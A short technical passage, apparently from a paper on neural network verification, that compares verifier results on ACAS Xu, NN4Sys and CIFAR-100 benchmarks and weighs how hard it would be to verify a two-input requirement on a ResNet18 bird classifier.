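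In the new monotonicity benchmark for ACAS Xu, all 50 queries had counterexamples, and four tools found one for every query. Finding a counterexample requires only one bad pair of inputs, so these results show little about how hard it is to prove a property of two runs. Results on NN4Sys, a benchmark about computer systems, are more encouraging because αβ-CROWN proved all 194 queries, some of which require a larger output for the larger of two inputs. The networks had up to 37 million parameters but at most 308 input dimensions.

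Verifying the general beak requirement would involve a mask network and two copies of Elboher and colleagues' bird classifier, a ResNet18, with every pixel of the original picture free to vary. The larger CIFAR-100 network in the competition has almost the same architecture. The best verifier left 40 of that benchmark's 200 queries undecided, even though each query involved only one copy of the network, much smaller pictures, and inputs limited to a box around a single photograph.
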